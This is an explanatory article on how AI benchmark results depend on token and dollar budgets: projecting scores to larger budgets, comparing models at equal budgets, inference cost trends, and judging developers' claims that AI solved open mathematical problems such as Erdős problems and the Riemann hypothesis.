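Another approach makes a rare behaviour common, then extrapolates back to its normal rate. *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes mixing the tested model's token probabilities with those of a second model that misbehaves more often. A commenter gave a toy example of how this can fail. The tested model calls a user a "numbskull" once in a million replies and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the second model often says "numbskull" and almost never "buffoon". Mixing in the second model makes only "numbskull" more common, so the extrapolation gives a rate of one insult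 in a million replies, about a tenth of the true rate.

### When projections fail

If no run succeeds at the budgets tested, the success rate shows no trend to extrapolate. A tester who fitted a line to completions of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, at 1 and 10 million tokens would have predicted zero at every budget, because no model finished it with less than 30 million. Plotting how many of its 32 steps were completed gives the tester more information. But an agent that completes the first 16 steps with 10 million tokens may need far more than that for the rest, or may be unable to do one of them at all.

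The rules of the test can also flatten a curve or change its slope. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they weren't. That is about 8 points per tenfold increase with feedback and 4 without it, for the same models and questions. Extending the no-feedback curve to 50 million tokens would reflect both the models' ability and the harness's rule against repeated answers. Testers should check why runs ended before fitting a curve.

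Agents may also work less productively late in a run. *When Agents Slow Down* measured this with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, by comparing the same agent's solutions at different budgets. Making independent attempts and keeping the best gains exactly 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in tokens, because the larger batch is ten times as likely to contain the better solution, and odds of 10 to 1 correspond to 400 points. The agents gained faster than this for part of the run, but their gains per tenfold increase then peaked and fell below 400 points. Extrapolating from the period of fast gains would have overestimated the later results.

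The opposite error occurs when a larger budget makes a new method possible. An agent with 10 million tokens might try cases by hand, while one with 100 million might first build a search program that then solves a dozen tasks. The shorter runs may show no sign of this improvement. Cerruti's attackers present a similar problem. They may use their money to write many versions of a prompt, have other models improve the attack, or move compute to whichever attempt looks most promising. A projection from one agent in one fixed harness doesn't account for these changes in method.

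### Testing a projection by withholding the largest budget

Testers can measure how well a projection works by making it before they run the largest budget they can afford:

1. Run every task up to a smaller cap, such as 10 million tokens, and record when each run succeeds or why it stops.
2. Write down the forecast for 100 million tokens, with its interval, the curve used and the range of budgets fitted. Include two simple rivals: a straight line, and no change from the score at 10 million.
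3. Choose some of the unsolved tasks at random and continue those runs to 100 million tokens. Choosing the most promising ones would bias the result upwards.
4. Compare the new successes with the forecast, both in total and task by task. A forecast can get the total right while being wrong about which tasks the agent will solve.
5. Repeat the exercise at lower budgets, for example by predicting the 10-million-token score from runs cut off at 1 million, and use all the errors to set the interval for the next projection.

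In each of the two invented benchmarks, 50 of the 100 tasks are unsolved at 10 million tokens. The straight line predicts that 10 of them will be solved by 100 million. If the line is right, a tester who continues 20 of the 50, picked at random, has only a 3% chance of seeing fewer than two successes. On the benchmark with research problems, where only two more tasks can be solved by 100 million tokens, the chance of seeing fewer than two is 84%. On the one with engineering projects, the tester should see about 14 successes. With one run per task, the whole evaluation uses at most 2.8 billion tokens, compared with up to 5.5 billion if the tester continues all 50.

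The scores that testers take from cut-off runs in step 5, like the curves in *OpenRUA*, don't come from agents told to work within the smaller budget. If the harness shows the agent its remaining tokens, testers should also do some new runs with the smaller cap and check whether the scores match. In step 1, they should not let the agent know that it will stop at 10 million tokens, or the continued runs will start from hurried work.

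A successful test of a forecast supports other forecasts that extend the budget by the same factor, for similar tasks in the same harness. Even if a forecast from 10 million to 100 million tokens is accurate, one from 10 million to 1 billion may still be wrong. Longer forecasts are also harder to test repeatedly. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each substance and divided them into non-overlapping sets for forecasting and checking, which allowed nine separate checks per substance for forecasts from 1,000 queries to 10,000, but only one for forecasts from 1,000 to 90,000.

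## Comparing models and tracking progress at different budgets

The performance gap between two models can be wide at one inference budget and narrow at another. Noam Brown gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which looked little better than its predecessor, GPT-5.4, when each ran at its maximum setting, but was much better when both used the same number of tokens.

Both observations can be true if the older model's maximum setting uses more tokens, as in these invented figures.

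| Tokens per task | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20% | 42% |
| 1 million | 40% | 58% |
| 10 million | 60% | 74% |
| 20 million | 65% | 78% (maximum setting) |
| 100 million | 76% (maximum setting) | not run |

The two models' best scores differ by 2 points, but at every budget that both ran, the newer one leads by 13 to 22 points. It reaches 60% with about 1.3 million tokens, while the older one needs 10 million. The best scores are useful to a buyer who wants the best answer at any price, but scores at equal budgets show how much the model improved. Two models can also have similar best scores because both have solved nearly everything in the benchmark, and then only harder tasks will separate them.

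Product names can hide a difference in budget. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with a setting that uses parallel compute. When a table lists the two in separate rows, those rows show one model at two budgets.

### When the leader changes

In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents on 48 research tasks in computer science. For most tasks, they took the code published with a paper, deleted the paper's contribution and asked the agent to write something better. A run passes only if the result beats the original on every measure, including on test cases the agent never saw. Claude Opus 5.5 passed most often, in 58% of its runs, and led at the largest budgets, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much cheaper model, led at the smallest.

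DeepSeek's lead is uncertain, partly because Mang and colleagues had only lower bounds for its costs. They also count a run that is still going at a given budget as having submitted nothing. Suppose two agents both have a passing solution after spending $2, and one stops at $3 while the other keeps polishing until $20. At a budget of $5, the first agent passes and the second fails. The low end of these curves therefore depends partly on when agents stop. Each agent also ran each task only once, and the intervals around the results distinguish agents only when their results are far apart.

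Models can sometimes be ranked even when their budgets differ. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026) reports that on its circuit layout benchmark, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task and GLM-5.3 averaged 0.48 with 34.5 million. If more tokens don't lower GLM-5.3's score, it would have scored no higher than 0.48 with 11.2 million, so Astra would still lead. The ranking could differ at budgets far below 11 million.

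### Matching the budgets

A fixed budget is "an arbitrary operating point", in the words of *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper about the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench. It found that the choice can change conclusions about how efficient individual models are, and that most of the gap between harnesses came from the time limit. It recommends a well-justified minimum budget and a check of how sensitive the results are to it. A fuller comparison could go as follows:

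1. Choose a unit and state how it counts each kind of token. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) counts an output token as two uncached input tokens and a cached token as a tenth of one. By that rule, the 80-turn repair of the date-handling program uses about 510,000 weighted tokens instead of 3.6 million, if the provider stores the conversation. The weights favour some models over others. At the example prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5, output costs five times as much as input, so a weight of two would flatter a model that writes a lot.
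2. Run every model on the same tasks in the same harness, up to the largest budget the tester can afford for all of them. *Beyond Success Rate* set this limit in dollars, didn't tell the agents about it, and read the success rate at every lower limit from the same runs.
3. Cover several powers of ten. *When Agents Slow Down* went from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and every system was still improving at the top of that range.
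4. At each budget, score the answer the agent has submitted so far, and report unfinished runs separately from wrong answers.
5. Report what the models spent as well as what they were allowed to spend. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) allows 393,216 output tokens for a basic agent run, and more for methods that need several. Since a method may stop early, equal allowances don't guarantee equal costs, and the paper gives the tokens and dollars used beside each accuracy.
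6. Compare the models task by task. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, the newer model alone solves 15 and the older model alone solves 5. The newer model's lead is 10 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 19. If the same scores of, say, 60% and 50% came from different sets of tasks, the interval would run from about −4 to 24.
7. Give the difference in score at several budgets, and the ratio of the budgets at which the models reach the same score. If the curves cross, give the range of budgets in which they do so, and don't extend either curve to find a crossing.

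### Time horizons under two caps

The budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. AISI tracks an 80% time horizon for hacking exercises, which is the length of exercise, in expert working time, that a model can solve 80% of the time. It capped every run at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years. Under that cap, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the frontier horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

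AISI later recalculated the horizons with a cap of 50 million tokens. The best models' horizon rose from roughly 2 to 14 hours, and another recent model's rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend became about 60% steeper. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling time as 40–50 days with the larger cap and 67–91 days with the smaller one. Both are much shorter than 4.7 months because the recalculation covers only recent models. Over a year, a horizon that doubles every 80 days grows about 24-fold, and one that doubles every 50 days about 160-fold.

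AISI describes its method as a "penalised-logistic fit to token-censored success rates". The natural reading is that a run counts as a success only if it succeeded within the cap. For each model and cap, the tester fits a curve to the success rates:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b · log₂ h)))

Here *h* is the human time in hours, *a* sets the success rate on one-hour tasks and *b* sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the *h* at which a − b · log₂ h equals ln 4, because an 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. The penalty discourages extreme values of *a* and *b*, which an ordinary fit can produce when a model solves almost every task. Unlike the Bayesian fit by Jorgensen and colleagues, this fit does not estimate what a capped run would have done with more tokens, so each horizon applies only to a particular cap.

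The next table shows what the two horizons would mean for individual tasks, with an assumed value of 0.8 for *b* in both cases.

| Human time | Success rate with a 2-hour horizon | Success rate with a 14-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1 hour | 90% | 99% |
| 4 hours | 64% | 94% |
| 8 hours | 45% | 88% |
| 16 hours | 27% | 77% |

The direction of the change is more reliable than the exact numbers, because most of the difference is on long tasks, where AISI has little data. When it published the 4.7-month estimate, its set had only six tasks of eight hours or more. The longest took 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon would be longer than any of them. AISI also reported that GPT-5.5 solved five of those six tasks on every attempt with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. That is hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of about 2 hours under the same cap, unless the later analysis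 used other tasks or the model did worse on shorter ones.

The trend line got steeper under the larger cap because newer models gained more from it. If every model's horizon had grown by the same factor, the line would have moved up without getting steeper. A cap removes only the successes that a model would have had later in the run. An agent that loses track of its work after 2 million tokens loses almost nothing from a cap of 2.5 million, while an agent that can keep going loses every task that needs more, and these tend to be the longest. A fixed cap therefore hides more of what models can do as they improve. This fits the gains in reach, the share of tasks a model can solve, that McFadyen and colleagues measured in newer models.

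### How much progress comes from spending more

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord attributes most of the recent gains in reasoning to using far more compute every time the model runs. A developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over all later use, but users pay for long outputs each time they run the model.

Ord's evidence starts with the charts OpenAI published when it announced o1. As Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) recounts, 100 times more inference compute raised o1's accuracy on AIME from around 20% to around 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from around 33% to around 66%. The training line is about half as steep on a logarithmic axis, so training would need roughly 10,000 times more compute to match the effect of 100 times more inference. According to Ord, the training somewhat improved answers of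 a given length, but it mainly let the model make good use of much longer answers, about 30 times longer in an early comparison. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he adds that METR's well-known chart of growing time horizons leaves out what the work cost.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objects that costs may be rising partly because agents are doing larger tasks, not just because they put more effort into the same ones, so he measures cost as a share of human cost. He expects an agent's cost to rise in proportion to task length at first, as a person's does, and then much faster as tasks approach the limit of its ability. He suggests that in some easily checked domains, an agent near that limit might need eight times the compute to complete tasks twice as long. If a new model handles longer tasks at the same share of human cost, its developer could repeat the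 gain without making AI less competitive with people. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts help clarify the question, but they can't settle it because they use invented data.

In AISI's figures, a token cap 20 times larger made the frontier horizon 7 times longer, so the token allowance per hour of human work rose about threefold. By Greenblatt's definition, some of that gain came from spending more on work of the same size. The agent still costs at most 3% as much as a human expert, given that AISI's earlier runs with 50 million tokens never cost more than $60 and 14 hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour costs $2,100. Progress also continued while the cap stayed at 2.5 million tokens. A growing allowance can't explain that, although newer models may have used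 more of the same allowance. GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 at equal tokens is further evidence of progress that doesn't depend on a larger allowance.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) makes a wider comparison, using benchmark results from Epoch AI and prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It estimates how fast scores rose over time, first ignoring cost and then holding the cost of running the benchmark constant. Among models that offered the best score for their price, progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast with cost held constant. At that rate, a score of 50% would rise to about 66% in a year, compared with about 79% when cost is ignored. Holding cost constant made less difference on mathematics and software tasks.

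This result supports Ord for one benchmark, but it is an association and depends on which models are in the sample. Among the seven models that set GPQA Diamond records, holding cost constant didn't change the estimated rate. This doesn't refute Ord, because the method can't reliably separate the effects of time and price with so few models.

Epoch AI accepts that longer outputs account for many of the gains but doubts that the gains will stay expensive. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took about 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Costs fall as models learn to reason more concisely, smaller models learn from the outputs of larger ones, and chips and software improve.

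Epoch AI also thinks the evidence about reinforcement learning is thin. The o1 charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and training methods have probably improved since. In one published comparison, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one, though at far smaller scales. Epoch AI has doubts about its own trend too, because small models trained on the outputs of larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and can be brittle elsewhere. The cost of real work may therefore be falling more slowly than the trend suggests.

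Epoch AI and Ord disagree partly because they consider different users. Someone who needs one fixed ability will pay less each year, as Epoch AI expects, but someone who always wants the newest ability may pay more, which is Ord's concern.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

If extra inference can replace training, a developer could train a smaller model and let it work longer. In August 2026, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla estimated how much extra inference this would take. He did the analysis for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views. He grouped public test results by the model's estimated training compute and the number of tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. He reports that models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 25 times as many tokens (1.4 orders of magnitude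 more) to average 70% on GPQA Diamond. However, the token counts he gives, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only 14. Both figures fall within an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires 10 to 100 times as much inference compute.

The exchange rate should be lower in compute than in tokens, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. Gundlach and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that compute per token grows with the square root of training compute. By that rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute would use about a third as much compute per token, so 14 to 25 times the tokens would take about 5 to 8 times the compute. The smaller model would use less compute in total, counting both training and use, only if running the larger one over its lifetime took less than about 13–25% of the compute used to train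 it. With heavier use, the larger model would take less total compute.

The data suggest that this rate varies, although the calculation assumes it is constant. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of which took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. The plateaus in the data also mean that, beyond some point, no amount of extra reasoning made up for less training.

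The training figures for most closed models are outsiders' estimates, and there were few results for each combination of training compute, tokens and release date. The tests were mostly in science and other fields with checkable answers. The analysis also didn't cover repeated attempts with a good verifier, which might change the rate.

### The falling price of a fixed result

*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. Gundlach and colleagues put the cost at about $3,000 per task. Less than two years later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% for $0.52 per task, a result that ARC Prize verified. The cost per task had fallen by a factor of nearly 6,000. Despite its cost, the o3 result was an early sign of what much cheaper models would soon be able to do.

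This is an extreme case. Estimates of the usual rate are lower, but they vary a lot.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, for a given ability | 5–10 times | 2.0–2.9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, practice AIME exams | 11.7 times | 1.9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 3.0 years |
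| MIRI fellowship analysis, index of several benchmarks | 73 times | 1.1 years |

If prices fell by a factor of five to ten each year, a $3,000 result would still cost about $95–270 after 18 months. The SWE-bench Verified estimate comes from 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from a 32-fold yearly fall to a rise in price. The estimate of 73 is the median across several levels of performance. A weighted average of the same data gives 32,000, or 27 if one level distorted by o1's very high cost is excluded. The rate also depends on how hard the result is to achieve. Gundlach and colleagues found a 31-fold yearly fall for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and a 1.7-fold fall for the lowest.

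Some of the fall in price comes from competition and cheaper hardware. To isolate technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, which sell at smaller profit margins because any company can host them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about threefold a year.

Meanwhile, the best available performance has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the record-holding model on their benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Both trends can hold at once. If the price of a given amount of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score requires 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did.

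A high-budget test can therefore give early warning, but it is hard to predict how long a result will take to become cheap. By the estimates in the table, a result that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 in one to three years. The price may stop falling before then, because the task may require a model of some minimum size. High-budget tests also cost more each year. Gundlach and colleagues found that a full run of SWE-bench Verified already cost thousands of dollars for some models, which is a heavy expense for a small academic group comparing several.

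## Judging a claim that AI solved an open mathematical problem

An open mathematical problem is one that nobody is known to have solved. A solution is useful in itself, and a model can't have copied it from an answer key. But the public has learned of most AI solutions from company announcements, not from tests that outsiders could inspect. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who discussed this in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, as saying that the evidence has mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Developers announce their successes but not their failures. They often leave out the number of attempts and the compute used, and they haven't published the prompts that would show how much skilled people guided the work. It can also be unclear how much of a solution already existed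 in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically gives different models the same problems.

### Questions to ask, in order

1. Who has checked the proof, and how? If the proof is wrong, nothing else about the claim matters. Counterexamples are often the easiest results to check. Several independent mathematicians verified one to the Jacobian conjecture that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Long written proofs take much more work.
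2. How many problems did the developer try? The number matters to anyone who wants to know how likely the model is to solve the next one.
3. What did the failures cost? Nobody knows in advance which attempts will succeed, so a buyer has to pay for all of them.
4. What did people supply? They may have chosen a promising problem, suggested the main idea, passed findings from one agent to another or repaired the final argument.
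5. Was the answer already in the literature? In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had in fact found solutions that other people had already published, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts. Tracking down forgotten papers is useful work, but it is a different ability from proving something new.
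6. Would an earlier or cheaper model have done it? If so, the credit may belong to the harness, the budget or the choice of problem.

### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. The author writes the claim and the argument as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. Claimed proofs of open problems need a check this strict because correct ones are so rare.

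The kernel can't check whether the claim in the code is the famous problem or an easier one that resembles it. Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, does part of this check. It starts from a trusted copy of the statement and rejects a submission that changes the statement, redefines a term in it or assumes anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. It then runs the whole proof through the kernel again. A person still has to confirm that the trusted copy matches what mathematicians meant.

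Confirming that an AI has solved an open problem can be difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine statements came from seven problems, and the agent had unambiguously resolved four of them. One of the other three problems asks about the "density" of a set of numbers, and "density" has several technical meanings. The agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved part of it under another, and a third version is still open.

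Requiring models to submit Lean code can also hide a success, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to formalize it. An OpenAI model's solution to Erdős's unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that the written proof could cite a deep theorem missing from Lean's standard library, while the Lean version had to prove that theorem from scratch.

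### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, answers most of the questions by design. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked the 68 he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 that were still open. A human solution to any of them had to merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It has Lean, a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet access or human help, and Comparator checks its proofs.

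A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems. It proved a conjecture about the prime factors of sums and disproved another about how many colours an infinite graph needs. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI also ran Astra on the same problems with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, Astra solved five problems at least once. One of the three additional problems it solved was the first on Bloom's list, a problem from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious one. The problem is to determine how large the numbers in a set must be if no two of its subsets have the same sum.

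To work out the cost-of-pass when failures cost more than successes, let *q* be the share of attempts that succeed. There are (1 − *q*)/*q* failures for every success, so

cost per solution = (average cost of a success) + (average cost of a failure) · (1 − q)/q

The fixed-budget run had two successes and 66 failures, or 33 failures per success. The successes cost $218 and $247, an average of about $232. If each failure cost $300, a solution cost about $232 + 33 × $300, or $10,100. This agrees with Adamczewski and Bloom's rough figure of $10,000.

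The test harness underestimated the cost of the runs because OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when Epoch AI ran the test, so the harness priced Astra's tokens at the lower rates of GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's own prices, runs that appeared to stop at $300 had spent $545–572. Epoch AI later recalculated every cost and rejected one solution, to the 1931 problem, because it had cost $405. The table includes that correction and the cost of the other attempts.

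| What the total includes | Total cost | Problems solved | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cheapest success on each problem | $1,586 | 5 | $317 |
| The fixed-budget run, with each failure counted as $300 | about $20,000 | 2 | about $10,000 |
| The same run at Astra's actual prices | about $37,000 | 2, or 3 with the $405 solution | $18,600, or $12,400 |
| All attempts | more than $220,000 | 5 | more than $44,000 |

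If an announcement counted only the successful runs, a solution would appear to cost around $300, less than a hundredth of the full cost. Even counting repeat solutions of the same problem, Astra's 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, or 2% of all spending. The cost of each new discovery also rose steeply, as the extra attempts solved only two problems that the first run hadn't, for about $90,000–100,000 each.

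The scores alone are weak evidence of Astra's lead over the other models, because a model that solves none of 68 problems could still have a true success rate of about 4%. The repeat runs are much stronger evidence. Astra solved its two benchmark problems in all ten attempts, never spending more than $271, while the four other models failed on both. On Bloom's initial reading, Astra's six solutions to the graph problem contained three distinct arguments, and its four solutions to the prime-factor problem contained another three. These results are hard to explain by a lucky guess or one remembered proof.

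The failures are much weaker evidence of what Astra can do. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved problems, about three for each, which is too few to rule out even a 63% chance of success per attempt on any one of them. Astra might also have done better with a larger budget or without having to write everything in Lean. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, including at least 12 that Astra had failed to solve in August.

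### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time, with some quantity growing without limit. One official version of the problem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that such a breakdown can happen. OpenAI said that large teams of agents worked for 88 hours and that researchers passed ideas between the teams.

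Human mathematicians were already close. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach of using the force to break the equations, Scientific American reported. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had worked on it for about a year with Anthropic's models. On 15 August they used it to prove a breakdown in the Euler equations, the simpler case of a fluid without friction, and checked the proof in Lean. They made the result public within a day of OpenAI's announcement, and Scientific American called it a major step towards Navier–Stokes.

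The agents therefore didn't have to discover the general approach if they already knew of it from the literature or their instructions. The researchers who passed ideas between teams may also have judged which ones were worth passing on. To measure the agents' own contribution, OpenAI could run the same teams with no human messages, and again with a prompt that doesn't point them to the forced version. Giving an earlier model the same hints would show how much of the result depended on the new model.

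The 88 hours is a duration, so nobody can work out how much compute the proof took without knowing the number of agents or tokens. A full total would also have to include OpenAI's unsuccessful attempts at other famous problems.

The proof has not yet been formally accepted. The Clay institute considers a prize only after a qualifying outlet has published the solution, two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it, so it could not consider one before September 2028. On 20 November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* still listed the Poincaré conjecture as the only solved Millennium problem. The prize rules are deliberately slow, and a public Lean proof checked by outsiders would be enough to settle whether the result is correct.

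### About 4,000 problems and one prompt

OpenAI's October 2026 release was much larger, with more than 700 proofs in 372 groups of related results. The company had tried about 4,000 problems. For most of them, one agent worked from one prompt. Each solution took about three hours' worth of compute on average.

The release gives the approximate number of problems attempted, which most announcements omit. If each group of proofs answers one problem, the success rate is 372 out of about 4,000, or 9%. Counting each proof as a solved problem would almost double that rate, because one problem can have several proofs.

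OpenAI didn't disclose how much compute the failures used. If each failed problem also took three hours, then with 9.75 failures per success, each solution took 3 + 9.75 × 3 hours, or about 32 hours of compute. This estimate depends heavily on that assumption. In Epoch AI's test, a failed run cost about 2.4 times as much as a successful one, because failed runs continued until they hit the limit. At that ratio, each of OpenAI's solutions would have taken about 73 hours. If its agents gave up on failed problems after one hour, the figure would be about 13 hours.

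These figures suggest that AI can solve an open problem without an enormous budget. Astra's two solutions in Epoch AI's fixed-budget run cost about $15 per hour of work, so 32 hours at that price would cost about $480. OpenAI's unreleased model may cost several times as much per hour, and its hours may not be comparable, but even at ten times that price, an ordinary research grant could cover most of these results. They also needed no large team of agents or continuous human guidance.

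OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, presented results on long-standing problems from an internal version of Astra. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. At Astra's later prices, they would cost about $4,000, or $400 per solution. But OpenAI described the ten as "a selection", and the estimate appears to cover only successful searches. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, at extra cost.

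The releases don't show that every open problem can be solved with little compute. An average of three hours can include a few results that took far longer, and the 4,000 problems surely vary in difficulty. Bloom has criticised the use of his whole catalogue as a benchmark because its problems vary in difficulty. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure, and their solutions were simple variations on known techniques.

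His list of 68 problems offers a partial check because he fixed it before the October release and OpenAI had no say in what went on it. Epoch AI reports that the release included solutions to many of the problems on the list. Some of OpenAI's successes were on problems that an expert had already judged important and hard, including ones where Astra had failed after spending more than $500. A better model probably explains part of the difference. OpenAI's agents may also have had an easier task if they could find an argument first and leave the Lean version for later. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, so those need to be counted separately.

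### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important unsolved problem in their field. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they can be. Independent checks were especially important because Alpöge works for Claude's developer.

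Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code for the Riemann Hypothesis, but no readable proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's standard library, where experts had vetted it long before there was a proof. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that its final theorem is exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, records that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

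A bug in one checker could let a false proof through, but several independently written checkers would be unlikely to all accept it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls the result as close to confirmation as anyone can currently offer. The Clay institute's two-year rule applies here too, so the prize is decided separately.

People supplied a substantial part of the proof. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, using a technique from calculus that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a possible substitute, a long chain of mathematical transformations, and guided Claude to the right setting. Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be and, by his account, "far outpaced" him near the end. He admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. *Claude and Levent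 Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the timeline in his letter, which starts with an OpenAI result related to Stepanov's method, announced on 6 October, and ends on 16 November. The proof therefore also drew on another company's AI result and six weeks of expert guidance.

It is hard to separate the newer model's contribution from that guidance. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. By November, Alpöge had a new idea and may have had a stronger model. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that he didn't say which version of Claude he used. It would help to test the August model with his November idea, and the November model with only the August instructions, to separate the two effects.

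Alpöge didn't disclose the compute either. Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that this omission matters because an ordinary user couldn't have afforded the work. The size of the code allows a crude estimate of the cost. Agents cost about $0.20 per line to write Carlini's C compiler and about $0.31 per line to port Bun. At those prices, the code's 17 million lines would cost $3.4–5.2 million. Writing them could have cost far less, because the lines average only about 14 characters and scripts may have generated many of them. The total could also be higher, because the estimate excludes the search for the proof. The post is probably right about this proof, but most of OpenAI's October results cost far less.

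### Selective reporting and real ability

Tao's criticism is about how much anyone can infer from announced successes, and it doesn't imply that the proofs are wrong. People who see a real advance in mathematical ability can fully accept his criticism. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls the results an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. One correct, original proof is enough to show this, however many failures the developer left out.

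Bloom, who has often been sceptical of claims based on his catalogue, makes a stronger argument from three of the Erdős problems that AI solved before September 2026. The three, which include the unit distance problem, were famous in their fields and the subject of numerous papers. He calls their solutions a "watershed moment" for AI in research mathematics. Leaving failed attempts out of the record doesn't make a famous problem easy, although everyone who tried it might have missed a simple solution. Bloom acknowledges this, and says experts need time to tell a new idea from a clever rearrangement of old ones.

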